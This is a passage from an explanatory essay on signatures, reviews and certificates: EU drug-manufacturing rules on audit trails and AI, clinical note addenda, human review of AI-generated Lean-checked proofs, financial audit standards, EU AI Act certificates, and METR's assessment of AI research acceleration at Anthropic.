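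The draft also calls for someone who wasn't involved in the work to review the audit trail, normally before the company releases the batch. The Qualified Person, who certifies batches for release in the EU, should have the results of any review that bears directly on certification. The draft says that reading every entry "may not be effective" and tells companies to concentrate on changes that suggest a problem, such as repeated tests or missing data. The Qualified Person may therefore sign for a batch based on a review that deliberately covered only part of the trail.

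After release, the company has to protect the data and its audit trail from changes for the rest of the retention period, for example by making them read-only. If Stein found the error a month later, she couldn't alter the batch record and would have to put her correction in a new record that refers to the old one.

These revisions are not final. The European Medicines Agency's *3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) set the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending the Commission finished texts of Annex 11, a related chapter on documentation and a new annex on AI. On 25 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* described all three as works in progress. Until the revision takes effect, manufacturers in the EU follow the 2011 version of Annex 11.

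### Human review in the draft AI annex

PIC/S's new *Annex 22* concerns AI models in "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The 2025 draft allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It says companies should not use generative AI, including large language models, for critical work. They may use it for other work if a qualified person is responsible for ensuring that the output is suitable.

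If the paragraph about batch 118 helped to decide whether the tablets were safe to sell, the draft would therefore rule out having a language model write it, even if Okafor signed it. The kernel's maintainers and the engineering boards instead allowed people to use AI fairly freely as long as a named person took responsibility for the result.

The draft lets a company do less testing of a permitted model if a human operator makes the final decision. The company must then include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's purpose, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the operator's training and "consistent performance" as it would for any other manual process. The operator may have to check every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model.

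Most review certificates lack the evidence this monitoring would supply. Nobody regularly measures how many bugs a particular kernel reviewer misses, and an engineer's seal doesn't include the engineer's error rate. A drug company could measure its operators by slipping records with known mistakes into their work and counting how many they caught. However, the draft doesn't prescribe a method, and it requires monitoring only where the company has cut back on testing the model.

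Another clause requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If inspectors at a factory miss 4 out of every 100 cracked vials, a model that takes over the job must miss no more than 4. To show this, the company must first measure its inspectors' miss rate, which it may never have done.

The ban on generative AI may be dropped. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, which announced a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026, reported that responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing such models. The agency asked experts what kind of human oversight a company would still need if it had automatic safeguards, and whether that oversight would be enough to ensure accuracy and accountability. It also asked whether any critical decisions would remain unsuitable for these models under every combination of safeguards and oversight. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026),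 from a meeting two weeks before the workshop, gave early 2027 as the annex's expected publication date.

### Approvals that were reasonable one at a time

The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool built by a European drug company in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The tool classified deviations, which are departures from the approved manufacturing process. It read a description of the incident, asked the person reporting it a few questions and proposed a level of risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each one looked reasonable.

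Later, the company and Bhandari compared several months of results from different sites. At one site, the tool had rated every deviation as medium or low risk, though some should have been high risk. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, whereas this site did packaging. It gave deviations a lower score when words such as "sterile" were missing.

A rough calculation shows why the pattern was easier to spot than the individual mistakes. Suppose one deviation in ten at the packaging site is truly high risk. A reviewer who sees "medium" on a single report has little reason for suspicion, because nine reports in ten should be medium or low. But if the tool were working properly and the deviations were independent, the chance of 60 in a row without a high one would be:

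0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0018

That is about one in 550. The evidence was in the series, and nobody had signed for the series.

Bhandari gives no counts, and this is one consultant's account of one client, so we can't tell from it how often such failures occur. But it is an example of a systematic error running through all of a company's records even though each had a named reviewer, a time and the label "approval". A more careful reader of each report might have caught some of the mistakes, since a packaging fault can be serious without involving sterility, but someone had to compare the sites to find the cause. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site where it hasn't been trained.

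### Addenda to clinical notes

Part 11 doesn't cover most notes doctors write in ordinary care, because FDA regulations don't require those notes. Other US rules do cover them, including 42 CFR 482.24, which applies to hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It requires the person responsible for providing or evaluating the care to authenticate each entry in the patient's record, with the date and time, whether a clinician typed the entry or an AI system drafted it.

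Suppose Samuel Reyes, a hospital doctor, uses an AI system that listens to appointments and drafts his notes. On Monday 9 November, a patient tells him that she stopped taking her blood thinner two weeks ago. The draft lists her as still taking it, and Reyes signs it at 17:05 without noticing the error. On Tuesday, a surgeon reads the note and postpones a minor operation because of the risk of bleeding. On Wednesday, the patient calls to ask why.

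Reyes should correct Monday's note with an addendum, a dated and signed addition that leaves the original text readable, rather than edit the sentence itself. He could write: "11 November 2026, 10:30. Correction: the patient stopped her blood thinner on 26 October. In my note of 9 November, I incorrectly wrote that she still takes it. S. Reyes."

The Medicare Program Integrity Manual, which instructs the contractors who check claims for payment, requires the record to clearly identify such a correction, show its date and author, and keep all the original content. On paper, the author can draw a single line through the mistake, leaving it legible, then sign and date the change. An electronic system needs a reliable way to show the original content, the modified content, and who made each change and when. Contractors must disregard entries that don't meet these conditions, even if the hospital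 then loses the payment.

Keeping the mistake visible protects the surgeon. Postponing the operation was sensible given the note as it read on Tuesday. If Reyes had overwritten the sentence, the surgeon would appear to have ignored a record that the patient was no longer taking the drug.

The patient can also ask for a correction under the federal health privacy rule, 45 CFR 164.526. The hospital normally has 60 days to respond. If it agrees, it must at least identify the affected records, attach the amendment or a link to it, and make reasonable efforts to inform anyone it knows has the wrong information and might rely on it in a way that harms her. If the hospital refuses because it believes the note is accurate, she can submit a statement of disagreement, which the hospital must attach or link to the disputed record. The record may then contain two dated, contradictory accounts.

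The hospital has to tell the surgeon about the addendum, whereas Ruth Adler's readers had to find her revocation themselves. An addendum at the bottom of a long record does little to help a doctor who reads only Monday's note, or a clinic that received a copy on Monday evening.

In both factories and hospitals, the signed text stays unchanged, and people correct it by adding to the record. This protection may start too late for AI drafts, because the rules on amendments preserve the note that Reyes signed but not necessarily the recording or the AI system's draft. If the hospital deletes both, a later reader can't tell whether a mistake in the note came from the system's transcription of the patient or from Reyes's edits.

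Deleting the recordings also makes it hard to measure how many errors clinicians miss when they sign. The most direct method is to compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings. Counting errors in the drafts would overestimate the number, because clinicians correct some of them, and counting addenda would underestimate it, because people write an addendum only when someone notices a mistake.

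### When the meaning becomes a default click

Part 11 requires a signed record to state what the signature means, but doesn't require the signer to choose that meaning. A company could set its software to fill in "Review" automatically at one step and "Approval" at the next. The draft of Annex 11 goes a little further and calls for systems to prompt the user for the meaning "where applicable", though the prompt could still have an answer already selected.

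The rules also make repeated signing quick. Under Part 11, someone who signs several records in one continuous session needs both parts of their signature, such as a user name and password, only for the first record, and one part for the rest. The draft of Annex 11 also accepts a password or a biometric check alone for signatures that follow immediately. This is a reasonable identity check, since the same person is probably still at the keyboard. But if Okafor has 60 records waiting, she can sign each one after the first by typing her password under a label the software has already supplied. Every record would show her name, the time and "Review", and an inspector couldn't tell from the signatures which ones she had read.

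Log times can expose the worst cases of signing without reading. An AI-drafted note of 900 words takes almost four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If the system's log shows that Reyes opened the note 20 seconds before signing, he can't have read it all at that speed. A longer gap is only weak evidence that he read it, because he may have been on the phone.

Under the draft of Annex 11, an employee who changes one number has to give a reason, and one who acknowledges a critical alarm has to add a comment explaining why. But someone who approves the whole record needs only a label. The draft could also require a short comment from approvers, such as "compared mixing time with printout, 36 minutes". People could paste the same comment into every record, but a specific one can be checked. If Okafor had written "26 minutes" in such a comment and the printout showed 36, anyone comparing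 the two would see her mistake.

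## Human review of AI-written mathematical proofs

It is less obvious what a human reviewer adds to a formal proof than to a drug factory's batch record, because anyone can rerun the check on the proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August 2026, is a test case. An unreleased AI model produced the arguments for ten new results, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then translated each argument into Lean. Lean's kernel accepts the formal proofs, so the theorems they state are correct.

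Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof*, assess the human reviews of all ten chapters. They disclose that they organised the review project and wrote part of what they assess. Krzysztof Sienicki also holds a chair at Naturally Intelligent Systems, which published the project's reviewer form on 15 August. Both authors say generative AI helped them write and check the article.

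### The Lean statement, the theorem and the announcement

The audit distinguishes between the proposition encoded in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript, and the achievement that OpenAI advertised. These can differ even if every proof is valid.

Chapter 8, for example, proves Ehrhart's volume conjecture. In two dimensions, the conjecture is about shapes without dents drawn on graph paper. If the only point inside such a shape where grid lines cross is its centre of mass, its area is at most 4.5 squares. The chapter proves the general limit, (n + 1)ⁿ / n!, for every dimension n. If the Lean version of the theorem had mistakenly covered only two dimensions, the kernel would still have accepted a correct proof of it. The kernel checks the proof against the Lean statement, not the manuscript, so it couldn't have detected that the other dimensions were missing. The refund program's specification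 had the same weakness.

| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal proof establish the proposition encoded in Lean? | Lean's kernel |
| Is that proposition the theorem in the manuscript? | A person who can read both, including the Lean definitions |
| Is the theorem the achievement that OpenAI advertised? | A person who knows the field and its literature |

Comparing the Lean statements with the manuscript is a fairly small job. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, OpenAI's repository lists twelve main results and the location of the Lean statement for each. A reader can compare those twelve statements, and the definitions they use, without working through 249 pages of proofs.

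The same file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents had done the reviewing so far. In May, by contrast, nine mathematicians had signed a companion paper to an earlier OpenAI result, the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI wrote of the ten new results that "we take responsibility for their correctness", but this promise is not a review certificate, and the announcement doesn't name anyone who compared the statements.

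Comparing a theorem with its publicity takes different knowledge. According to the announcement, Chapter 7 proves "polynomial-factor hardness" for the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a regular n-dimensional grid nearest to a given target. The chapter shows that it is hard even to find a grid point at most n^(1/400) times as far away as the nearest one. The description is accurate, since that factor is polynomial, but readers may have imagined something larger than the factor of about 1.035 it gives for a million dimensions. A later preprint, which Sienicki and Sienicki cite as a stronger theorem, raises the exponent to just under 1/8, which makes the factor for a million dimensions almost 5.6.

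The publicity was also wrong about earlier work on the problems. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted OpenAI on the day of the release as saying that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Mathematicians objected, as reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge traced the key step of another chapter to papers from 2016 and 2019. OpenAI then changed the wording. Checking the proofs in Lean could not have settled these objections, because a proof's validity does not depend on who thought of it first.

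### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

People also need to check the written argument, because the Lean proof may use a different one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and declares both factors nonnegative. At x = 0 this product is −1, whereas p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write their argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true, but the proof they had supplied was still wrong.

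Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's later paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean lemma needs m + 5, so it proves a weaker result. They claim only that Lean hasn't checked the written proof, not that the proof is wrong.

A gap that a reviewer finds in a written proof normally puts the theorem in doubt, but not if Lean has accepted the theorem and someone has confirmed that the formal statement is the right one. The gap still matters to mathematicians who want to understand why the theorem holds or use the method elsewhere.

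### The 18 assessments

By 27 August 2026 the review project had collected 23 documents, of which 18 were assessments of particular chapters. Every chapter had at least one assessment, but with only 18 for ten chapters, at least two chapters had only one. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating the 18 assessments as the work of 18 independent reviewers. The assessments differed in depth of proof checking, independence, and how much AI help their authors had.

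The audit keeps apart outcomes that a bare "approved" would merge:

| Outcome | State of the record |
|---|---|
| Confirmed error | No substantive error in a main result has survived scrutiny. |
| Unresolved gap in a written proof | Some remain, above all in Chapter 8. |
| Incomplete checking | Reviewers only partly reconstructed several difficult steps. |
| Withdrawn objection | The authors withdrew one of their own, about Chapter 6. |

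"No error found" is weak evidence for a step that nobody reconstructed, and the record so far doesn't show how much of each chapter was reconstructed. The authors therefore reject the claims that people have independently reproduced all ten proofs and that Lean has verified everything in the book.

Later research also provides evidence. Other mathematicians have used the method of Chapter 3, and independent work supports the conclusion of Chapter 4. Using a method in a new proof is a demanding test because an error in the method may make the new proof fail. According to the audit, a stronger theorem implies a weaker one only if their assumptions match, and an entry in a reference work such as MathWorld shows that people have noticed a result, not that they have checked it.

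The 18 assessments add little to Lean's check of whether the encoded theorems are true. They are more useful as evidence about the written proofs, and chapters 6 and 8 are the most instructive in that respect.

### The missing overbar in Chapter 6

Chapter 6 is about a game in which a referee questions two players who can't communicate but may share an entangled quantum state. The referee plays n copies of the game with them at once, and they win only if they win every copy. The chapter proves that if the players can't win one copy of the game with certainty, their chance of winning all n falls exponentially as n grows. This needs proof because the players can coordinate their answers across copies.

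An early lemma looks for a small set D of copies with a useful property: given that the players have won every copy in D, they win a randomly chosen remaining copy with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof builds D step by step:

1. Start with D empty.
2. Work out the average probability of losing a remaining copy, given that the players have won every copy in D. If it is at most δ, stop.
3. Otherwise, at least one remaining copy has a losing probability above δ. Add it to D and return to step 2.

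Each copy added to D multiplies the probability of having won every copy in D by less than 1 − δ. That probability can't fall below ϑ, the chance of winning all n copies, so the procedure adds at most ln(1/ϑ)/δ copies. If ϑ is 0.001 and δ is 0.1, D never has more than 69 copies.

In the first version of their paper, dated 3 August, Sienicki and Sienicki reported that the printed proof had the condition in step 2 backwards. As they read it, the procedure continued if the average probability of *winning* was above δ. In their counterexample, δ = 0.1 and the players always win or lose two copies together, winning with probability 0.95. The average winning probability is above 0.1, so the procedure continues and must find a copy with a losing probability above 0.1. No such copy exists, because both have a losing probability of 0.05.

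They supplied a corrected proof and suggested that the formula was missing a complement symbol, which marks the opposite event. More generally, they concluded that a plausible AI-generated argument can hide a small but decisive reversal.

OpenAI's manuscript did contain the missing mark, an overbar (a line above a symbol), but software had dropped it when extracting the text from the PDF. The authors withdrew their objection because their counterexample, though sound, refuted a formula that OpenAI hadn't printed. The September version of the paper uses the episode to argue that human criticism needs checking too.

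Identifying the file more carefully wouldn't have prevented the mistake. The first version already gave the PDF's date, page number and SHA-256 digest. A digest shows which file a reviewer worked from, but not whether their software displayed it correctly. A Lean check wouldn't have settled the matter either. The objection was only to the lemma's printed proof, not to its truth, so someone had to look at the typeset page.

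### Disagreement over Chapter 8

The reviewers of Chapter 8, on Ehrhart's conjecture, found no error but disagreed about whether the written proof was clear enough to check. Sienicki and Sienicki single out some of the transitions between pieces of analysis and name the chapter as the clearest priority for further work.

A specialist may fill in a missing step in a proof without noticing that it was missing, while a careful reader from a neighbouring field may get stuck there. If both signed certificates that said only "no error found", the certificates would look the same, even though only the specialist had followed the proof. A certificate's scope statement should therefore let reviewers record "I couldn't check this step", which is different from both approval and rejection.

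A follow-up preprint studies which shapes reach the maximum volume. The audit classifies it as complementary, since such work can build on the theorem without verifying the original proof. The disagreement will probably last until someone writes out the disputed steps in full.

### A standard header and a fixed manifest

The review project keeps its reports in a public archive, with a web page where people can add comments. That page changes over time, so a reader can't tell from it exactly which documents the audit covered. Sienicki and Sienicki propose a standard header for each report and an immutable manifest, meaning a fixed list of the collection's contents. Together these would record:

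- permanent identifiers for the documents, and the date of each report
- the exact version of the manuscript and its digest
- the reviewer's status and expertise
- what the reviewer checked, and which dependencies remain unresolved
- who or what wrote the report, where disclosed, and any significant use of AI or formal tools
- the version of the Lean code, where relevant

A digest of every report in the manifest would make later changes and removals detectable.

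The proposal would also keep a withdrawn objection in the record, with the reason for its withdrawal. Whether this should be a general rule is a separate question, but it is clearly useful in the Chapter 6 case. A reader who finds the August version can learn why its correction was unnecessary, and another reviewer using the same extraction software can learn to check for missing bars. The proposed header might not have exposed the problem beforehand, since it has no explicit entry for whether the reviewer read the typeset page or extracted text.

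### How Fyan cancels an approval

The proposed header ties a review to one version of a whole manuscript. *FYAN* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates mathematical documents into Lean and approves each theorem statement separately. Fyan stores each approved Lean statement with the source text and definitions used for the comparison. If the statement or its source later changes, the approval becomes stale, and the system can't mark the theorem complete until it has a current approval.

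The proof underneath can change freely, because Lean checks it again. Fyan requires a new approval only for changes that Lean can't check, which is better than dismissing approvals after any change in the diff, as GitHub does.

No person gives the approval. An AI model supplies the evidence and ordinary code makes the decision:

1. The model breaks the source text into its logical parts, with quotations, before it has seen any Lean. A separate call to the model reviews the result.
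2. Code divides the source and the Lean statement into objects, assumptions and conclusions.
3. The model pairs the corresponding parts and classifies any differences.
4. Code checks that the record is complete and consistent, grades each comparison from 0 to 3, and gives the whole statement its lowest grade. By default, it approves a statement graded 2 or 3.

Suppose the source assumes that x is between 0 and 1, but the Lean statement assumes only that x is positive. The condition x < 1 has no match in the Lean statement, so the code records an omission. The Lean statement is stronger because it assumes less, and proving it would also prove the original. Fyan still returns such statements for repair by default because their meaning differs from the source's. If an administrator relaxes this setting, the system accepts the changed statement but requires a Lean proof that it implies a version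 matching the source.

Mathematicians can inspect the work and offer advice, which Fyan inserts as comments, but they can't edit a protected statement or force an approval. Fyan's approval isn't a review certificate, because no named person has made a judgment. It isn't a formal certificate either. Anyone can rerun the code that computes the grade, but the grade depends on how the model classifies each difference, so the model is part of the trusted base.

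Zhao and colleagues tested Fyan on 300 pairs of source and Lean statements, half of which experts had labelled inconsistent. Fyan caught 87.3% of the inconsistent pairs, compared with 82.0% when the same model judged the pairs directly. Fyan also rejected 39 of the 150 pairs labelled consistent, while direct judgement rejected 8. The researchers then rechecked the labels against a stricter standard and changed 56 from consistent to inconsistent. With the new labels, Fyan caught 77.7% of the inconsistent pairs and direct judgement caught 63.6%.

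The stricter standard is built into Fyan, so the new labels may favor Fyan, although the simpler method had instructions to apply that standard too. Even on these labels, Fyan approved 46 of the 206 inconsistent statements. In each case, the model had recorded a real difference as a harmless change of form. A mistaken approval like this would stay current until someone edited the statement or its source.

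*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) translates papers on economics and computation into Lean, and its dashboard shows each statement from a paper beside its Lean version. A human reviewer marks whether the two match, and the system stores the reviewer's identity, the time and any comments. The proofs can exceed 100,000 lines, but the reviewer reads only the definitions and theorem statements. Garg still calls this step the key bottleneck because it needs people who can read Lean.

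### Recording which choices a person made

The bottleneck worsened in October 2026, when OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts. About 42% of the main results had Lean formalisations. Reviewing all 719 manuscripts at the August project's rate of 1.8 assessments per chapter would take about 1,300 assessments.

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, published a framework in November that reserves people's attention for decisions software can't make. AI agents run several checking tools on each claim, and an audit, which may also be the work of an AI, compares what the tools checked with what the author wrote. A person decides at four points:

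1. Before the tools run, the person states the claims, what would count as success, and how to read any wording that matters.
2. After the tools run, the person reviews how the software interpreted ambiguous claims.
3. After the audit, the person decides what to do about each mismatch. They can order another attempt, accept the mismatch with a label, change the claim openly, or stop.
4. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and settles borderline entries in the record of who did what.

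That record, called a dialog report, quotes the person's words. It includes a "correction ledger", which counts the messages in each direction between the person and the AI that changed the next technical step, the scope of the work or the conditions for success. Eigner and colleagues decline to give an overall percentage of AI work because one conceptual correction and thousands of lines of generated code can't be measured in the same unit. The report is more informative than the label "authorship" on a factory record because it shows what the person decided.

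Their trial, on 21 October, used two claims. The first was that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n, and the second was that the maximum of x·e^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.3679, so whether the second claim is true depends on whether the author meant 0.37 exactly or to two decimal places. The software detected the ambiguity before running any tools and tested both readings.

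| Claim | Wolfram Language | MATLAB | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 divides n³ − n | Proved | Proved, with one step outside the software's check | Proved |
| The maximum is exactly 0.37 | Refuted | Inconclusive | Refuted |
| The maximum is 0.37 after rounding | Proved | Inconclusive | Proved |

The trial shows why a verdict needs to state which reading it covers. It did not test the human decisions, because it stopped before anyone chose between the readings, and the researchers didn't run the audit or produce a dialog report. The same AI also wrote the input for all three tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way each time.

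Another weakness is that a person who didn't specify the reading at the start sees the results before choosing one. The framework forbids the software from picking the reading that is easiest to confirm, but an author who had meant exactly 0.37 could look at the table and say they had meant the rounded value all along. The dialog report would correctly record this as a human choice, and a reader could see that it came after the results.

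## Auditors' reports and outside reviews of AI companies

Accounting rules define what counts as correct before a financial auditor looks at a company's accounts. Auditing rules set how much checking the auditor must do, and the auditor names both sets of rules in the signed report. For companies listed in the United States, the auditing rules come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that Congress created after Enron and other accounting scandals.

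Suppose Tarn Foods closes its accounts on 31 December 2025, and its auditor, Pell & Moss, dates its report 20 February 2026. If the auditor is satisfied, it writes that, in its opinion, the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances on 31 December and its results for the year, under US accounting principles.

An error is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the overall picture. Losing $3,000 of petty cash wouldn't make the opinion wrong, but $30 million of invented sales would. Pell & Moss also explains in the report that it planned its work to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The PCAOB treats this as high but not absolute assurance. Auditors test samples of transactions, and executives who commit fraud may forge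 the evidence.

The standards divide the remaining risk into the chance that the accounts are materially wrong before the audit and the chance that the audit misses it. If these chances were 20% and 10%, the auditor would approve misstated accounts in 2% of its audits (0.2 × 0.1). The PCAOB requires the risk to be "appropriately low" but gives no number, and an investor can't work one out from the report.

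This is still a stronger claim than a Linux reviewer's. The reviewer claims only to know of no serious problem, whereas Pell & Moss claims to have searched hard enough that it would probably have found one if there were one.

The audit firm signs the report, and the partner who led the audit is named in a separate form that the PCAOB makes public. The report's date can't be earlier than the day the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. A report can also carry a second, later date that covers only a particular note. If Tarn settles a lawsuit on 1 March, before releasing its accounts, and adds the settlement to Note 12, Pell & Moss can date its report "20 February 2026, except for Note 12, as to which the date is 1 March 2026".

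### Closing the audit file

Pell & Moss also keeps a file of its work under PCAOB standard AS 1215, *Audit Documentation*. The file must allow an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. It must show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. It must also include any evidence the team found on a significant issue that contradicts its final conclusion.

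The firm must finish the audit work before it releases the report. It then has 14 days to assemble the final file. The limit was 45 days until the PCAOB shortened it in a 2024 rule change, which took effect first for larger firms. After the file closes, nobody may remove anything from it, and each addition must show the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for adding it. The firm keeps the file for seven years.

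An addendum to a clinical note works similarly. AS 1215 prohibits deletion but doesn't require digests or timestamps that would expose it. In 2016 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million in a case that included altering audit papers before an inspection.

### Facts that come to light after signing

In June, a former warehouse manager tells Pell & Moss that $30 million of the stock that Tarn counted on 31 December had already spoiled. The auditor has no duty to go on investigating Tarn after signing, but it can't ignore information like this. Under the PCAOB's AS 2905, it has to work through these steps:

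1. It finds out, as soon as practicable, whether the information is reliable and whether the facts existed at the date of its report.
2. If so, it decides whether they would have affected the report, and whether people who would care about them are still relying on the accounts.
3. If both are true, it advises Tarn to disclose the facts and their effect. This often means issuing revised accounts with a new auditor's report. If the effect will take time to work out, Tarn should first warn people not to rely on the old accounts.
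4. If Tarn refuses, the auditor informs every director. Unless Tarn then agrees, it tells the company, the regulators and anyone it knows to be relying on the report that they should stop.

A fire that destroyed the stock in July wouldn't trigger any of this, because the stock was sound when Tarn counted it. Similarly, a later change in the online shop's return policy differs from a bug that Ruth Adler missed, because the bug was already there when she did her review.

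The February report stays in the securities regulator's public database, so an investor who bought shares in April can still show what the auditor had said. Tarn normally has four business days to announce that investors shouldn't rely on its earlier accounts. But the announcement is a separate filing, so someone who opens only the original accounts may not see it.

### EU certificates for high-risk AI systems

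Tarn's accounts describe a finished year, whereas an AI product may change every month after someone certifies it. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets requirements for data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and other aspects of "high-risk" AI systems. For some of these systems, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product and issue a certificate.

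Many high-risk systems will never have one. The Act lets the makers of hiring and credit-scoring systems, for example, assess their own products. It requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need it under other laws, such as many medical devices.

Under Article 44 of the Act, a certificate for software that searches railway camera footage for missing people can last at most four years. The limit is five years for AI covered by the EU's product-safety laws. The notified body can extend the certificate after reassessing the software. If it finds that the software no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the company fixes the problem by a deadline that it sets. The body must give reasons, and the company can appeal.

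The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that wasn't planned for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Retraining the software to look for pickpockets would qualify, but correcting a spelling mistake in a menu wouldn't. In Florida, the same correction to an engineer's drawing would void its digital seal. The company has to tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or purpose, and the body decides whether to do a new assessment or issue a supplement to the certificate. This is a better safeguard than the kernel's rule, which lets a patch's author decide whether old approvals still apply, though the company still decides which changes to report.

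Some systems continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes that the maker specified in advance, and that the original assessment covered, don't count as substantial modifications. Unlike a certificate tied to a digest, the certificate can therefore apply to versions of the software that didn't exist when the notified body issued it.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including biometrics and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Nobody yet knows how readily notified bodies will withdraw certificates, or how much change they will tolerate.

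### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An EU certificate doesn't show how quickly an AI company is developing its next model, which matters because a company that uses AI to speed up its own research leaves regulators and the public less time to prepare for each new model. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

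The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

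In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic called this kind of arrangement "employee-like access". But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked to use the unreleased models nor got the chance to. METR worked from the company's records and interviews with its staff. With access to the models, it could have rerun some of the tests, much as a financial auditor would normally confirm Tarn's account balance with its bank.

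METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the team agreed. The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many AI tests.

| Estimate | Current speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
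| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Brinsa also notes that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

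METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the result, and the result may be useless.

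Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened its summary by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That opening omitted the phrase "well-specified tasks", which limits the scope of METR's conclusion. METR was uncertain how far the gains carried over to less clearly defined work.

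### Anthropic's August estimate of the acceleration

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had already told the public. Anthropic issues Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. In the public version from August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

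METR had also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

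The public sentence was consistent with that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the public version left out Anthropic's doubt about whether it was above or below 2. An auditor's opinion has to meet a harder test, because accounts can contain accurate figures and still fail to present a company's finances fairly.

That doubt mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speed-up in progress. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. METR's reviewers agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. They also thought it plausible that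 those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra works at METR but hadn't taken part in the project or seen the unredacted assessment. From the public version, she concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. The figures don't fully confirm this, because METR's comparison period and the policy's may differ. If Anthropic's fastest sustained earlier rate was 20% above its average for March 2024 to October 2025, double that average would be only 1.67 times the fastest rate.

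Anthropic had just told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

If Tarn's accounts had left out something this important, Pell & Moss would have had to press for a correction and, if Tarn refused, warn the people relying on the accounts. METR published its criticism, but no comparable standard required METR to seek a corrected Risk Report or Anthropic to issue one.

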